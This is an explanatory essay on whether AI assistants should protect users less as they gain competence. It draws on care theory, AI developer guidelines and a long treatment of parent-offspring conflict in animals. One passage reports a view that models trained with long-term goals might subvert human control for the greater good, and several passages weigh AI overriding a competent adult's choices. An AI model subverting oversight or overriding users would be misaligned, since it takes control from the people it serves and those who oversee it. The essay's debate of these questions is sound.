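# Should an AI protect people less as they become more capable?

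## What it means for protection to taper

To taper a kind of protection is to reduce it gradually as the protected person becomes more capable. Parents gradually stop protecting their children, and teachers do something similar with students, as do physiotherapists with patients who are learning to walk again. AI assistants now advise people on money, health and work, and some can act in those matters directly, so their designers have to decide whether an assistant should protect someone less as that person becomes more capable.

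Dana, an invented example, is nineteen and has just moved into her first flat. She has a job, rent to pay, and an AI assistant that can read her bank account and move money in it. She has never kept a household budget. By twenty-six she budgets with little thought and has saved $20,000. She wants to put most of it into the shares of a single company, though she has never invested before. Over those seven years, new versions have also made the assistant far better with money.

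### Four kinds of protection

The assistant can protect Dana in four ways, and each can rise or fall without the others.

Concern means caring how Dana fares, whether or not any action follows. An AI can have concern without feeling anything, as long as it gives weight to her welfare when choosing between responses. The assistant might notice that she is spending more than she earns, see that she is already cutting back, and do nothing. Help is doing a task for her or supplying what she needs for it, such as sorting her spending into categories or paying the electricity bill. A warning tells her about a risk and leaves the choice to her. For example, the assistant might tell her that her rent and the payments on the car she likes would together exceed her wages. An override blocks or changes her choice for her own good, as when the assistant cancels the car payment. Philosophers call this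 paternalism, which is soft if her choice was uninformed or involuntary, and hard otherwise.

Seven years later, the assistant could place the share order for her, point out that one bad year at one company might cost her half the money, or refuse to release the funds. Whether a refusal counts as an override depends on what else she can do. If she can place the order in her bank's app in two minutes, she has lost only a little help, but if the assistant is her only way into the account, the refusal blocks her choice.

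*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values of its AI model Claude, separates these kinds using small software examples. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them, so the user gets a warning without help. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

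Too much help and too much override also cause different problems. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) scores supportive chatbots with a function that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and penalizes dependency and coercion. Its benchmark lists reassurance dependence and overprotection as separate failures. If Dana couldn't buy groceries without asking the assistant to approve the basket, that would be reassurance dependence, even if nobody had ever blocked a purchase.

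Concern and help are the easiest pair to confuse. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) examines the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child, and argues that concern should persist while the right action varies. In Balogh's simulated world, a person asks for water and a neural network has two steps in which to serve the request. If the water is clean, the network can hand it over. If the water is poisoned, handing it over is the worst thing the network can do, and working on its own task leaves too little time to help safely, so the only acceptable move is to replace the water first. The concern is the same in both situations. Nobody in that world learns to fetch their own water, though, so the experiment supports the distinction but doesn't show whether help should shrink.

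### Competence, principals and the two scales

Competence is how well a person can make and carry out a particular kind of decision without help. It varies by the kind of decision, so Dana at twenty-six can be experienced with budgets but a beginner at shares. An assistant that used a single measure of her competence would either explain an electricity bill she already understands or raise no concerns about her first investment.

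Age is a poor stand-in for competence, but it is the one that companies use most openly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for how its models behave, describes additional safeguards for users under eighteen. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be over eighteen, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat a user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public unless context suggests otherwise. Without such context, both companies treat Dana the same at nineteen and at twenty-six, so protection today is closer to a single step at eighteen than to a taper.

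A principal is the person on whose behalf an AI acts, in this case Dana. Askell and colleagues use the word more widely, for anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including Anthropic and the businesses that build products on Claude. If Dana's bank supplied the assistant, the bank would be a principal in that wider sense, and its interests might differ from hers. Her flatmate is not a principal in either sense. An assistant that refuses to help Dana cheat the flatmate out of a deposit is protecting the flatmate, so Dana's competence has no bearing on whether it should refuse.

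The question also applies to humanity as a whole, which could become more capable in absolute terms but less capable relative to AI. People with AI can do more than people without it. But *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes AI research as moving towards systems that look after their users, and *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) considers what follows if AI becomes the more capable party.

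Rousse starts from a danger that the AI researcher Stuart Russell named "human enfeeblement", in which people gradually lose the know-how that keeps their civilisation running as machines take over more work. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be in people's capacity to care about things at all, which needs practice. An assistant that always picks the best budget for Dana takes away occasions for her to work out what she wants the money for. The argument is philosophical and has no measurements behind it, but it does show how a choice that is reasonable for one person can harm society when everyone makes it. Dana may be right, for herself, never to learn how to file a tax return, but if nobody learns, nobody will be able to check the machine's arithmetic.

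*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) makes another comparison that is easy to confuse with both of these. It compares humans to parents and AI to a child, and argues that human control should shrink as the AI matures. Dana's case is instead about how much freedom AI should leave to people.

### What care is for

How protection should change depends on its purpose, which the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik's account of care helps clarify. In *Introduction: The Social Science of Caregiving*, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe care as asymmetric, because the carer has resources that the other person lacks, and altruistic, because the carer gives them in response to that lack, regardless of return.

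Neither feature is enough alone. *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele and colleagues, 2025) points out that dominance is also asymmetric, but the weaker party gives up its goals for the stronger one's. In care, the stronger party serves the weaker one because it has the advantage. Friends who trade favours are generous to each other, but they expect the favours to even out over time, while a parent can cook for a child for decades without expecting that. An AI assistant has the asymmetry, at least in some subjects, but Dana may be paying a monthly fee for it, which looks more like buying a service than receiving care.

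Gopnik describes three possible aims of care. The first is the person's objective good, as when a carer gives medicine to an elderly parent. The second is the person's good as that person sees it, as when a carer goes along with a father who is determined to stay in a house that is no longer safe. The third is autonomy, where the carer provides enough resources for the person to pursue their own goals, as people usually hope to do for adolescents.

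The assistant would treat Dana's $20,000 differently under each aim. If it aimed at her objective good, it would push her towards a spread of investments, and ease off only once she chose about as well alone as with its guidance. If it aimed at her good as she sees it, it would buy shares in a company she believes in, provided she understood the risk and wanted to back it. She may want that kind of help just as much at fifty, so there is no obvious reason for it to decrease. If it aimed at her autonomy, it would show her how to read the company's accounts and then leave the decision to her. Only this last aim makes tapering part of the goal, because the assistant succeeds when she needs it less.

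In *Computational Principles of Caregiving* (2024), the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner expresses the aim of autonomy mathematically by defining caring actions as those that maximise how well the cared-for person does later, when they must act alone. *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with two periods. In Dana's case, $U_1$ is how well she does while the assistant is with her, and $U_2$ is how well she does afterwards without it. In ordinary models of helping, the helper chooses actions that raise $U_1$, but in this model the caregiver chooses actions that maximise the expected value of $U_2$. Paying every bill for Dana raises $U_1$, but letting her miss one small bill and pay the late fee may do more for $U_2$. The model therefore favours some exposure to manageable risk over complete protection.

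The best strategy in such a model is generally too hard to compute, so a designer could only approximate it. The model also assumes that the carer eventually leaves, as parents do. But Dana may have her assistant for the rest of her life, and the designer would then have to justify giving $U_2$ so much weight.

Christian holds that true care must empower people to stop needing it, and also that a carer must sometimes say no. Christian suggests several possible grounds for refusing. The carer may have its own preferences, or may be acting for the person's future self, who will be grateful. It may be siding with the person's higher purposes against a passing impulse, or relying on some objective notion of what is good for them. A parent who pulls a child away from an electrical socket can appeal to any of these. In the case of Dana's shares, the grounds no longer clearly agree, because at forty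 she might be grateful for a refusal or might resent it for good.

### Four positions

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open the question of when an AI may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term good. There are four recurring answers to this question.

One view is that protection should stay constant. Dana's welfare matters as much at twenty-six as it did at nineteen, she now has far more money to lose, and skilled people still get tired and fall for fraud. A safeguard that switches off because she has done well lately may be missing when she needs it.

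A second answer is that an AI should help and override people less as they become more competent, but should stay concerned for them and perhaps keep warning them. People learn by doing things themselves, so an assistant that keeps paying Dana's bills and vetoing her purchases may leave her no more capable than she was at nineteen. Kleiman-Weiner's model is the most exact version of this reasoning.

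Others hold that nobody should override a competent adult, even if an AI has much better judgment. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), an unusual proposal to give AI systems an engineered worldview, states that the AI may offer help and information but does not override a competent person's informed refusal, even of life-saving help. Askell and colleagues come close to this view when they write that Claude can express concern about a legal but very dangerous activity and should respect that the decision belongs to the person.

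The last answer is that an assistant should obey instructions within fixed limits and should not act as a carer at all. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models follow a chain of command in which users can change the defaults but not a smaller set of hard rules.

The assistant's own improvement sharpens the disagreement between tapering override and ruling it out. Suppose that Dana, deciding alone, makes sound decisions about money 60% of the time at nineteen and 80% at twenty-six, while the assistant goes from 70% to 95% over the same years. Her competence has risen by a third, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 15. An assistant that overrode her whenever the gap was large enough would interfere more when she was twenty-six than when she was nineteen, and more again with each new version. A rule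 tied to her own competence avoids this, and so does a flat ban on overriding competent adults. Anyone who defends override because the AI knows better has to explain why the interference should ever stop.

A separate argument for obedience within limits concerns the safety of the AI rather than Dana. In a comment under *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong, one reader reports the view that training a model to have long-term goals makes it easier for the model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows the day's instructions has less reason to subvert that control. OpenAI also argues that if a company trained its models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

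Askell and colleagues reply that even narrow training can have broad effects on a model's character. They argue that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about whoever it is talking to. The two companies differ less on this than the contrast suggests, since OpenAI also commits to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue. In OpenAI's scheme, the people who write the rules supply much of the concern for Dana.

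### Why weaning is a useful comparison

Weaning is the best-studied case of a more capable agent ending its care for a less capable one. In many species, biologists can measure how much milk a mother gives, how often her young try to feed and how they grow, and can observe what happens when the young want to keep feeding after the mother wants to stop. Nobody has comparable records of an AI assistant withdrawing from a person's life over years.

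Care also continues after weaning. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, notes that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, while humans, even in forager societies, are not self-sufficient until at least fifteen. Human children stop nursing long before that, and other kinds of provision continue for a decade or more. Someone who wants to taper help but keep concern has this pattern in mind for Dana.

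Gopnik also warns that explaining where a moral intuition comes from is different from endorsing it, so the age at which a baboon stops nursing cannot settle what an assistant owes a twenty-six-year-old. Biology can show why the timing is so often in dispute. A mother loses the calories that go into her milk, but her reproductive success depends on her young surviving, so she has reasons both to continue nursing and to stop. Her young have slightly different reasons, and the biologist Robert Trivers's theory of parent-offspring conflict starts from that difference.

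## Why a parent and its young disagree about when care should stop

Before Trivers, evolutionary biologists asked how much care would most benefit the parent giving it, and mostly treated the young as passive recipients. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (*American Zoologist*, 1974), Trivers asked how much care would most benefit the young animal and got a different answer.

Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does that raises one offspring's chance of surviving and lowers the parent's ability to invest in other offspring. Milk counts if producing it delays the mother's next pregnancy or leaves her thinner for it. A call that warns all her young at once and does her no harm doesn't count. An AI assistant has no other offspring, so anyone who applies the theory to one has to find a substitute for them.

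### From Hamilton's rule to the caribou calf

Trivers built on a rule that the biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964. An animal that helps a relative may leave fewer young of its own, yet the genes behind the help can still spread, because the relative may carry them too. If the help costs the helper $C$ and gives the relative $B$, both in expected surviving offspring, selection favours helping when

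$$rB > C$$

Here $r$ is relatedness, the chance that a gene in one individual is present in a relative by common descent. Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000), in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*, show how to calculate it for two young of the same mother. A rare gene that the first got from its mother has an even chance of being in the second. A rare gene from its father has an even chance only if the second has the same father, and almost no chance otherwise. If $s$ is the probability that they share a father, then

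$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}\right) = \frac{1+s}{4}$$

This gives 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half siblings.

Trivers's example is a caribou calf. When the calf is newborn, milk greatly helps it survive and takes little from its mother. As the calf learns to graze, each feed helps it less and may take more from her, because a bigger calf drinks more. Let $B$ now be what the calf gains from further nursing and $C$ what the mother's future calves lose by it.

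The mother is equally related to all her calves. A gene in her has a 1/2 chance of being in the calf that gains and a 1/2 chance of being in any calf that loses, so the two halves cancel and she does best to continue while $B > C$. The calf carries its own genes for certain but shares each of them with a future sibling only with probability $r$. It therefore does best to continue while $B > rC$. Dividing both conditions by $C$ gives the range in which they disagree:

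$$r < \frac{B}{C} < 1$$

This is the weaning conflict, the period when selection favours parents that stop providing care and young that keep getting it. Neither animal has to calculate anything. During this period, genes that make calves persist tend to leave more copies of themselves, and so do genes that make mothers refuse. Outside it, there is no conflict. When the ratio of benefit to cost is above 1, both do better if nursing continues, and when it is below $r$, even the calf's genes do better if the milk goes to a sibling.

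A made-up schedule shows how long the dispute might last. Suppose that

$$\frac{B}{C} = 4 \times 2^{-t}$$

with $t$ in months since birth. The ratio starts at 4 and halves every month, reaching 1 at month 2, 1/2 at month 3 and 1/4 at month 4.

| Months since birth | B/C | Best for the mother | Best for the calf, if later calves are full siblings | Best for the calf, if later calves are half siblings |
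|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 down to 1 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 2 to 3 | 1 down to 1/2 | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| 3 to 4 | 1/2 down to 1/4 | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| After 4 | Below 1/4 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The conflict lasts from month 2 to month 3 with full siblings, and from month 2 to month 4 with half siblings. If the next calf has an even chance of having the same father, $r$ is 3/8 and the conflict ends at about month 3.4.

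The mother's stopping point is month 2 in every case, because she is equally related to all her calves, whoever their fathers are. The dispute is shorter when the calf learns to graze sooner and becomes independent faster. If the ratio halved every two months instead of every month, the conflict in the full-sibling case would last two months.

### How much care, as well as how long

In the schedule, nursing is either on or off. But a mother can also give more or less milk on a given day, and she and her young can disagree about the amount even while both do better if nursing continues.

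Let $x$ be the amount of investment, with $B = 2\sqrt{x}$ and $C = x$. The square root means that each extra unit does the young less good than the one before, while the cost rises steadily. The parent does best at the $x$ that maximises

$$2\sqrt{x} - x$$

The slope of this is $1/\sqrt{x} - 1$, which is zero at $x = 1$. The young, if its siblings are full siblings, counts only half the cost and does best at the maximum of

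$$2\sqrt{x} - \frac{x}{2}$$

The slope is now $1/\sqrt{x} - 1/2$, which is zero at $x = 4$. The best amount for the young is therefore four times the best amount for its parent. At 4 units the benefit and the cost are both 4, so the parent would gain nothing overall. At 1 unit the benefit is twice the cost, but the parent still does best to stop there because the next unit would add more cost than benefit. A mother may therefore refuse one feed and still nurse her young for weeks.

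The factor of four comes from the particular curves. Trivers's general point is only that the best amount of care is higher for the young than for the parent, because the young give less weight to what their siblings lose.

Trivers expected conflict to grow over the period of care. The benefit of a feed falls as the young learns to feed itself, and the cost tends to rise with its size, so the ratio of benefit to cost falls into the range where parent and young disagree. He also expected parents to respond most readily to their youngest and most helpless offspring, so an older one gets less for the same cry and has more to gain by crying harder. He allowed for exceptions, such as human pregnancy, where the conflict could be fiercer before birth than after it if a heavier baby is much more likely to survive its first weeks and carrying it takes more out of the mother than some of the nursing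 that follows.

### The young as psychological manipulators

A calf can't force its mother to nurse it, because she is bigger and more experienced and she has the milk. Trivers therefore expected the young to rely on psychological tactics rather than strength.

These tactics grow out of communication that benefits both parent and young. The young usually knows better than its parent how hungry it is, so a parent that responds to crying wastes less care than one that guesses. The young also signals when it has had enough, for example by smiling or wagging its tail. While the two agree about feeding, such a display can be an honest signal, meaning one that reliably reflects the sender's need or condition.

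Once parents respond to crying, though, a young animal can cry when it isn't very hungry and get more than its parent would otherwise give. It can also hold back signs of contentment until it gets what it wants. Selection should then favour parents that can tell real need from exaggeration, and young that exaggerate more convincingly. Trivers expected parents to get better at spotting exaggeration with practice, so an older mother would be harder to fool than one raising her first young.

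Another tactic is regression. Parents respond more to younger offspring, so an older one can return to the gestures and sounds of an earlier stage to get the care it would have received then. Psychologists had long described children returning to babyish behaviour under stress. Trivers suggested that this behaviour might have a function, at least when child and parent disagree about care.

The suggestion is hard for any carer to apply because regression can also be a sign of real need. A weaned infant that clings to its mother might be ill or frightened, or it might cling because that gets it more milk. A mother who ignored all such behaviour would avoid being fooled but would sometimes leave a sick infant without care.

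Trivers did not claim that young animals plan any of this. A behaviour can get an animal extra care without the animal intending it. A crying infant, for example, can be genuinely upset and also get more food by crying.

### The disagreement over how the young should behave

The less-cited second half of Trivers's paper is about how the young behave towards their relatives. A parent is equally related to two full siblings, so it gains from any act between them that does more good than harm, but each sibling values itself twice as much as the other.

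Suppose a child can give its sister food worth 2 units to itself and 3 to her. The parent's genes gain from the gift, because the family is 1 unit better off. The child's genes lose 2 and gain only 1.5, because a full sister shares half of them on average. If the food were worth 5 to the sister, the child's genes would gain as well. Selection favours the child giving only when $B > 2C$, but favours the parent encouraging it whenever $B > C$, where $B$ is the sister's gain and $C$ is the child's loss.

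Parent and child also disagree about selfish acts. Suppose a child can take something worth 3 to itself, but a full sibling loses 4 as a result. The parent does best to prevent this, but the child's genes gain 3 and lose only 2, half of the sibling's loss.

The gap widens with more distant relatives. A child shares a gene with its cousin (its mother's sister's child) with probability 1/8, so selection favours generosity towards the cousin only when the cousin gains more than eight times what the child loses. The mother is related to her sister's child by 1/4 and to her own child by 1/2, so she does best if her child is generous whenever the cousin gains more than twice what the child loses.

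Parental guidance therefore serves the parent's interests as well as the child's. A child has every reason to accept some of it, such as being taught which plants are poisonous. But a parent also gains by making its young somewhat more generous to relatives than is best for the young themselves. Trivers applied this to family arguments. A parent may favour an early bedtime because a rested child makes fewer demands the next day, and may prefer chores to card games because chores help the household. Trivers also suspected that parents overstate how much of their influence is teaching, since children have less reason to resist being taught than being moulded to suit the parent. In the extreme case, a parent could gain by steering one of its young into never breeding and helping its siblings instead.

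At weaning, the young wants more care than the parent gives. In the disagreement over behaviour, the parent tries to influence the young in ways that the young benefits from resisting. A teenager who asks for money but rejects advice on how to spend it may be behaving as expected in both conflicts. More care would not resolve the second conflict, because some of what the parent offers as care is the influence the young is resisting.

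Trivers illustrated this part with examples from family life and didn't measure it. Bedtimes can serve the child too, and parents pass on customs that may have little to do with their genetic interests. But the reasoning doesn't depend on those examples, and others have since applied it to influences other than advice. Wells (2014), in *Adaptive variability in the duration of critical windows of plasticity*, considers how a fetus adjusts its growth to the conditions it will be born into. The fetus has no direct access to the outside world, so its main source of information is its mother's metabolism. This mostly benefits the fetus because her body smooths out short-term shortages, which is why birth weights fall only modestly in famines. But selection has shaped her metabolism to spread resources over all her young, so a fetus that depends on her signals "is also open to maternal manipulation".

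Wells also connects this influence to the end of care. While the mother buffers her young from the environment, their growth can respond to nutrition, but once she withdraws, many of their traits have to become fixed to protect them from less stable conditions. The number of filtering units in a kidney is set by birth, for instance, whereas the pancreas keeps responding to nutrition into infancy. A dispute about when care should stop may therefore affect how long the young stay adaptable. This part of the argument is a hypothesis that fits the timing of development, and Wells has not measured how far any mother's signals depart from what would suit her infant.

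### Alexander's claim that parents must win

Trivers's inequalities show where parents and their young disagree, but not which side wins. In the same year, the biologist Richard Alexander argued that parents win. According to *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Manipulation* (2013), a book chapter introducing an excerpt from Alexander's paper, this argument was part of a new idea, "parental manipulation", which he used to explain insect societies whose workers raise their siblings instead of breeding.

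Alexander had a genetic argument and a physical one. In the genetic argument, a gene makes a calf take more milk than is best for her mother. The calf gains at first, but when she grows up, her own calves inherit the gene and take too much milk from her. Alexander reasoned that she ends up with fewer descendants, so the gene can't spread.

The biologist Richard Dawkins agreed that selfishness has this drawback but denied that it stops a gene for selfishness from spreading. Suppose that a calf with such a gene takes extra milk, which raises its own chance of survival by 3 percentage points and lowers a future full sibling's by 4. Its mother raises slightly fewer young in total, as Alexander said. But the calf certainly carries the gene, while the sibling has only a half chance of carrying it, so carriers gain 3 points and lose 2 on average. More of the surviving young therefore carry the gene,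 and it spreads even though fewer young survive. Alexander later accepted this reply and withdrew the genetic argument.

The physical argument was that parents are bigger and stronger. Bergstrom and Bergstrom point out that the economist Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion about human families, also in 1974. In Becker's "Rotten Kid Theorem", a rich and benevolent head of the household makes gifts to selfish children, and each child does best by raising the whole family's income. Economists later showed that this depends on special assumptions. A child who acts first, for example by spending all its money, may get larger gifts than the parent would have chosen to make.

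Biologists raised similar doubts about the power of animal parents. Dawkins pointed out that a young animal may have information about its own condition that its parent can only guess at. Amotz Zahavi proposed that a chick could in effect blackmail its parent by screaming until it was fed, because the noise might attract a predator and the parent would risk losing the chick if it didn't feed it.

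Bergstrom and Bergstrom model this blackmail genetically. A ewe has one lamb this year and another next year. Weaning the first lamb later makes it more likely to survive but makes the second less likely to, so the best weaning age is different for the ewe and the first lamb, as in Trivers's theory. The first lamb inherits a rule that makes it bleat loudly enough to attract wolves if its mother refuses to nurse it before a certain age. A rational lamb would not carry out that threat, and a rational mother would ignore it, but an inherited rule doesn't have to be rational when it takes effect.

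If each mutation changes only lambs or only ewes, any weaning age between the ewe's best age and the lamb's can persist. Suppose that every ewe offers milk until some age in that range and every lamb insists on getting it until then. A lamb that demands milk for longer will bleat itself to death when its mother refuses, and a ewe that stops sooner will lose her lamb. Neither can do better by changing alone, even though the ewe is stronger.

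The result changes if the gene for behaviour as a lamb and the gene for behaviour as a mother are so close together on a chromosome that they are always inherited together. A combination that makes lambs accept what their mother offers and makes ewes wean at the best age for the mother can then spread through any population that weans at a different age, and nothing in the model can displace it. The mother's advantage is weaker if the genes are sometimes separated. If reproduction separates them one time in ten, the combination is sure to spread only where the existing weaning age reduces the number of ewes' surviving lambs by more than a tenth.

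Ewes with the package can at first raise fewer lambs than other ewes, because any of their first lambs that didn't inherit it still bleat and get eaten. The package spreads anyway, since the lambs that die are the ones without it. This is close to Dawkins's point, but here it favours the parents. Alexander's conclusion can therefore be right under particular genetic conditions, though not for the reason he first gave. Bergstrom and Bergstrom don't estimate how closely such genes are linked in real sheep.

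### Few predictions, and some later tests

By the mid-1990s many biologists were also dissatisfied because the theory had produced few testable predictions. To locate the disputed range, a researcher has to measure $B$ and $C$ in units of surviving offspring, which is very hard to do in the field. The range is also compatible with a loud fight, a quiet compromise or complete control by one side. Even a loud fight at weaning doesn't prove that interests conflict, because a mother and calf with identical interests might still need some noisy exchange to establish how hungry the calf is.

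Some researchers responded by modelling how the conflict ends, which gives firmer predictions about behaviour. Others looked for traces of the conflict in the genes of the young, as *Troubled sleep* (Haig, 2014) does for human infants who wake at night to nurse.

Nicholas Blurton Jones and da Costa proposed that an infant's night waking delays the birth of a sibling. Frequent nursing, especially at night, tends to suppress ovulation, so an infant that keeps waking its mother may postpone her next pregnancy. The delay can matter a great deal where food is scarce and infections are common. In rural Senegal, 16% of children died in their second year if a sibling was born during that year, compared with 4% otherwise. A mother could still leave more surviving children by having the next one sooner, even though each was more likely to die. The best interval between births is therefore longer for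 the infant than for its mother. In this case, $B$ is the infant's survival and $C$ is the number of its siblings.

The timing of night waking is roughly what the hypothesis predicts. Few breastfeeding mothers would have ovulated in the first months, so waking to prevent it would have achieved little then. Infant sleep becomes more broken after six months, when a new pregnancy becomes more likely, and gradually settles later. Breastfed infants also wake more than bottle-fed ones. Among breastfed infants, those who don't nurse at night sleep longer than those who do, a difference not explained by the common suggestion that formula takes longer to digest than human milk. This fits Haig's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that infants wake more when waking brings milk.

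The genetic evidence comes from imprinted genes, which work differently depending on which parent they came from. Haig extends Trivers's reasoning to these genes. A gene that an infant got from its mother has an even chance of being in her next child, but a gene from its father has a lower chance because the next child may have a different father. On the caribou schedule, if the next calf has an even chance of having the same father, genes from the mother favour nursing until month 3 and genes from the father until month 4. In human infants, then, genes from the father should promote more waking and suckling.

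Two rare disorders help test the hypothesis, since both can result from the loss of the same group of imprinted genes on chromosome 15. In Prader-Willi syndrome the father's copy is missing, and infants suck feebly, cry weakly and sleep a lot. In Angelman syndrome the mother's copy is missing, and infants wake often at night. Both differences are in the predicted direction. But both syndromes also disturb development in many other ways, and a single pair of disorders can't rule out that the sleep patterns are side effects. Haig says the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't claim that it is proof.

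Mothers may have evolved their own responses. Some proteins in human milk break down into fragments that bind to opioid receptors. In experiments, such fragments increased quiet sleep in rat pups, but nobody knows what they do in human infants.

Haig distinguishes fitness, which selection increases, from health and well-being. The World Fertility Survey found that a family trying to have as many surviving children as possible would keep having them as fast as it could, despite the many extra deaths, and the survey's report declined to recommend "a pattern with such disastrous human consequences". The parent's best stopping point in Trivers's model is best only for fitness, and is not the age at which a mother ought to wean. A tired parent who doesn't respond to every waking isn't harming the child by the standard that most people care about. Haig advises parents that some tension is normal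 and that small differences in care are unlikely to do lasting damage.

The same reasoning applies before birth. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025) proposes that a fetus does best to stay in the womb slightly longer than is best for its mother. The difference produces a conflict only if both mother and fetus influence when labour begins.

Good evidence supports the second condition. In family studies, the fetus's genes account for 11 to 35% of the variation in the length of pregnancy and the mother's genes for 13 to 23%, with most of the rest due to the environment. Fathers matter too, presumably through the genes they pass to the fetus. Among women whose first baby came very early, those who had their next with a different partner were 33% less likely to have another very early birth than those who had it with the same partner.

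The evidence that the best times differ is weaker. Using records of about 3.55 million single births in the United States in 2022, Furness found that the average baby weighed 3,272 grams, while deaths in the first weeks were rarest between 3,500 and 3,700 grams. The theory predicts this gap if birth weight is a compromise. Pregnancies lasted 38.45 weeks on average, and deaths were rarest at 39 to 40 weeks. But the median was 39 weeks, inside the safest range, and a minority of very early births can lower the average even if mothers don't generally deliver early. The figures also cover only the baby's survival, so they can't show what time is best for the mother.

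The evidence from imprinting disorders is less clear for the timing of birth than for sleep. If genes from the father favour a longer pregnancy, an excess of their activity should delay birth. But 39.4% of births are premature in Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome, which involves such an excess, and 41% are premature in Silver-Russell syndrome, which involves the opposite imbalance. Furness suggests that babies with Beckwith-Wiedemann grow so large that they have to be born early, and that babies with Silver-Russell are born early because this spares the mother. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that can explain early birth from either imbalance is barely tested by these cases, so they do little to answer the old complaint about its testability.

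Furness expects the disputed period to be short, because a fetus that stays too long endangers itself as well as its mother. Furness also suggests, more speculatively, that a history of conflict has made the timing of labour less stable, and that this contributes to the high rate of premature birth. If so, a drug that delays labour without treating its cause could benefit the baby but do some harm to the mother's health, and inducing labour early for convenience could do the reverse.

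## How animals settle the disagreement

Trivers's model gives the range of times in which a mother and her calf disagree about nursing, but not when in that range nursing stops. Biologists call this kind of model a battleground model. A resolution model predicts where in the range the animals end up, and it has to include things that Trivers could leave out, such as which animal controls the food and how much the young lose by begging for it.

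Most models of how animals settle the disagreement are about begging, which in young birds means calling, gaping and stretching towards a parent that has food. The models differ mainly on whether parents or young decide who gets fed.

### Honest signalling, where parents control the food

In 1991 the biologist Charles Godfray modelled a parent that decides how much food to give but can't see how much its chick needs. The chick knows its own need and can beg more or less intensely. Godfray showed that begging can be an honest signal if begging has some downside for the chick.

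A simplified example shows why. Suppose that $y$ units of food are worth $2n\sqrt{y}$ to a chick, where $n$ is its need, and cost its future siblings $y$. A parent that knew $n$ would do best to give $n^2$, while a chick whose future siblings are full siblings does best with $4n^2$. But the parent sees only the begging. If it takes the display at face value, a chick that begs as though its need were $m$ gets $m^2$ units, and its genes gain

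$$2nm - \frac{m^2}{2} - k(m)$$

where the middle term is half of what its siblings lose and $k(m)$ is the cost of begging. If begging is free, the total is highest at $m = 2n$, so every chick begs as though it needed twice as much as it does. Parents that believed these displays would overfeed every chick.

Suppose that begging takes effort equal to a loss of $m^2/2$. The total becomes $2nm - m^2$, which is highest at $m = n$, so the chick does best to show its true need. A chick with a need of 1 gains 1 unit if it begs honestly. If it begs as though its need were 2, it gets four times the food but gains nothing overall, because the effort and the loss to its siblings cancel the benefit. When the chick begs honestly, the parent gives the amount that is best for the parent. But a chick with a need of 1 still loses half a unit to the effort of begging, and that is a loss to its parent as well.

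Early models predicted that begging would be honest at one particular cost. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, point out that this prediction assumes that a signal's cost doesn't depend on the chick's condition. Suppose instead that a chick incurs a cost only for exaggerating, at a rate of $n$ for each unit by which its displayed need exceeds its true need. A chick with a need of 1 then gains 1.5 by being honest and 1 by doubling its display. The cost of lying keeps it honest, even though its honest signal costs nothing. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* describes a similar shift in recent theory, away from the costs that honest signallers incur.

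Finding that begging does nestlings little harm is therefore weak evidence against honest signalling, and experiments disagree about whether it harms them. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* reports harm that didn't appear over a shorter period. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* found no harm to the health of nestlings that begged harder.

### Scramble competition, where the young control it

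In scramble models, a parent passively feeds whichever chick presents the strongest stimulus, such as the widest mouth or the highest neck. *Role of begging and sibling competition* (Rodríguez Gironés, 2001) describes a version in which the parent uses begging to decide how much to invest in the whole brood, but competition among the chicks determines each one's share.

Suppose two unrelated chicks compete for a meal that is divided in proportion to how much each begs. One is hungrier, so the whole meal is worth 2 units to it and only 1 to its nestmate. If each chooses the amount of begging that serves it best given what the other does, the hungrier chick spends 4/9 of a unit on begging and the other spends 2/9. The hungrier chick therefore begs twice as hard and gets two-thirds of the food.

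A researcher watching this nest would see that hungrier chicks beg more, that chicks that beg more get more food, and that begging is costly. Honest signalling models predict the same three things, yet the parent in this example hasn't decided anything. Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002) argue in *Begging for control* that many studies cited as support for honest signalling fit scramble competition just as well. They suggest begging may be honest only when there is little potential for conflict and food isn't scarce.

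In a scramble for food, chicks should beg less when they are competing with close relatives. If two equally hungry chicks compete for a meal worth 1 unit to each, each spends 1/4 of a unit on begging if they are unrelated but only 1/8 if they are full siblings, because a full sibling counts half of its nestmate's loss as its own.

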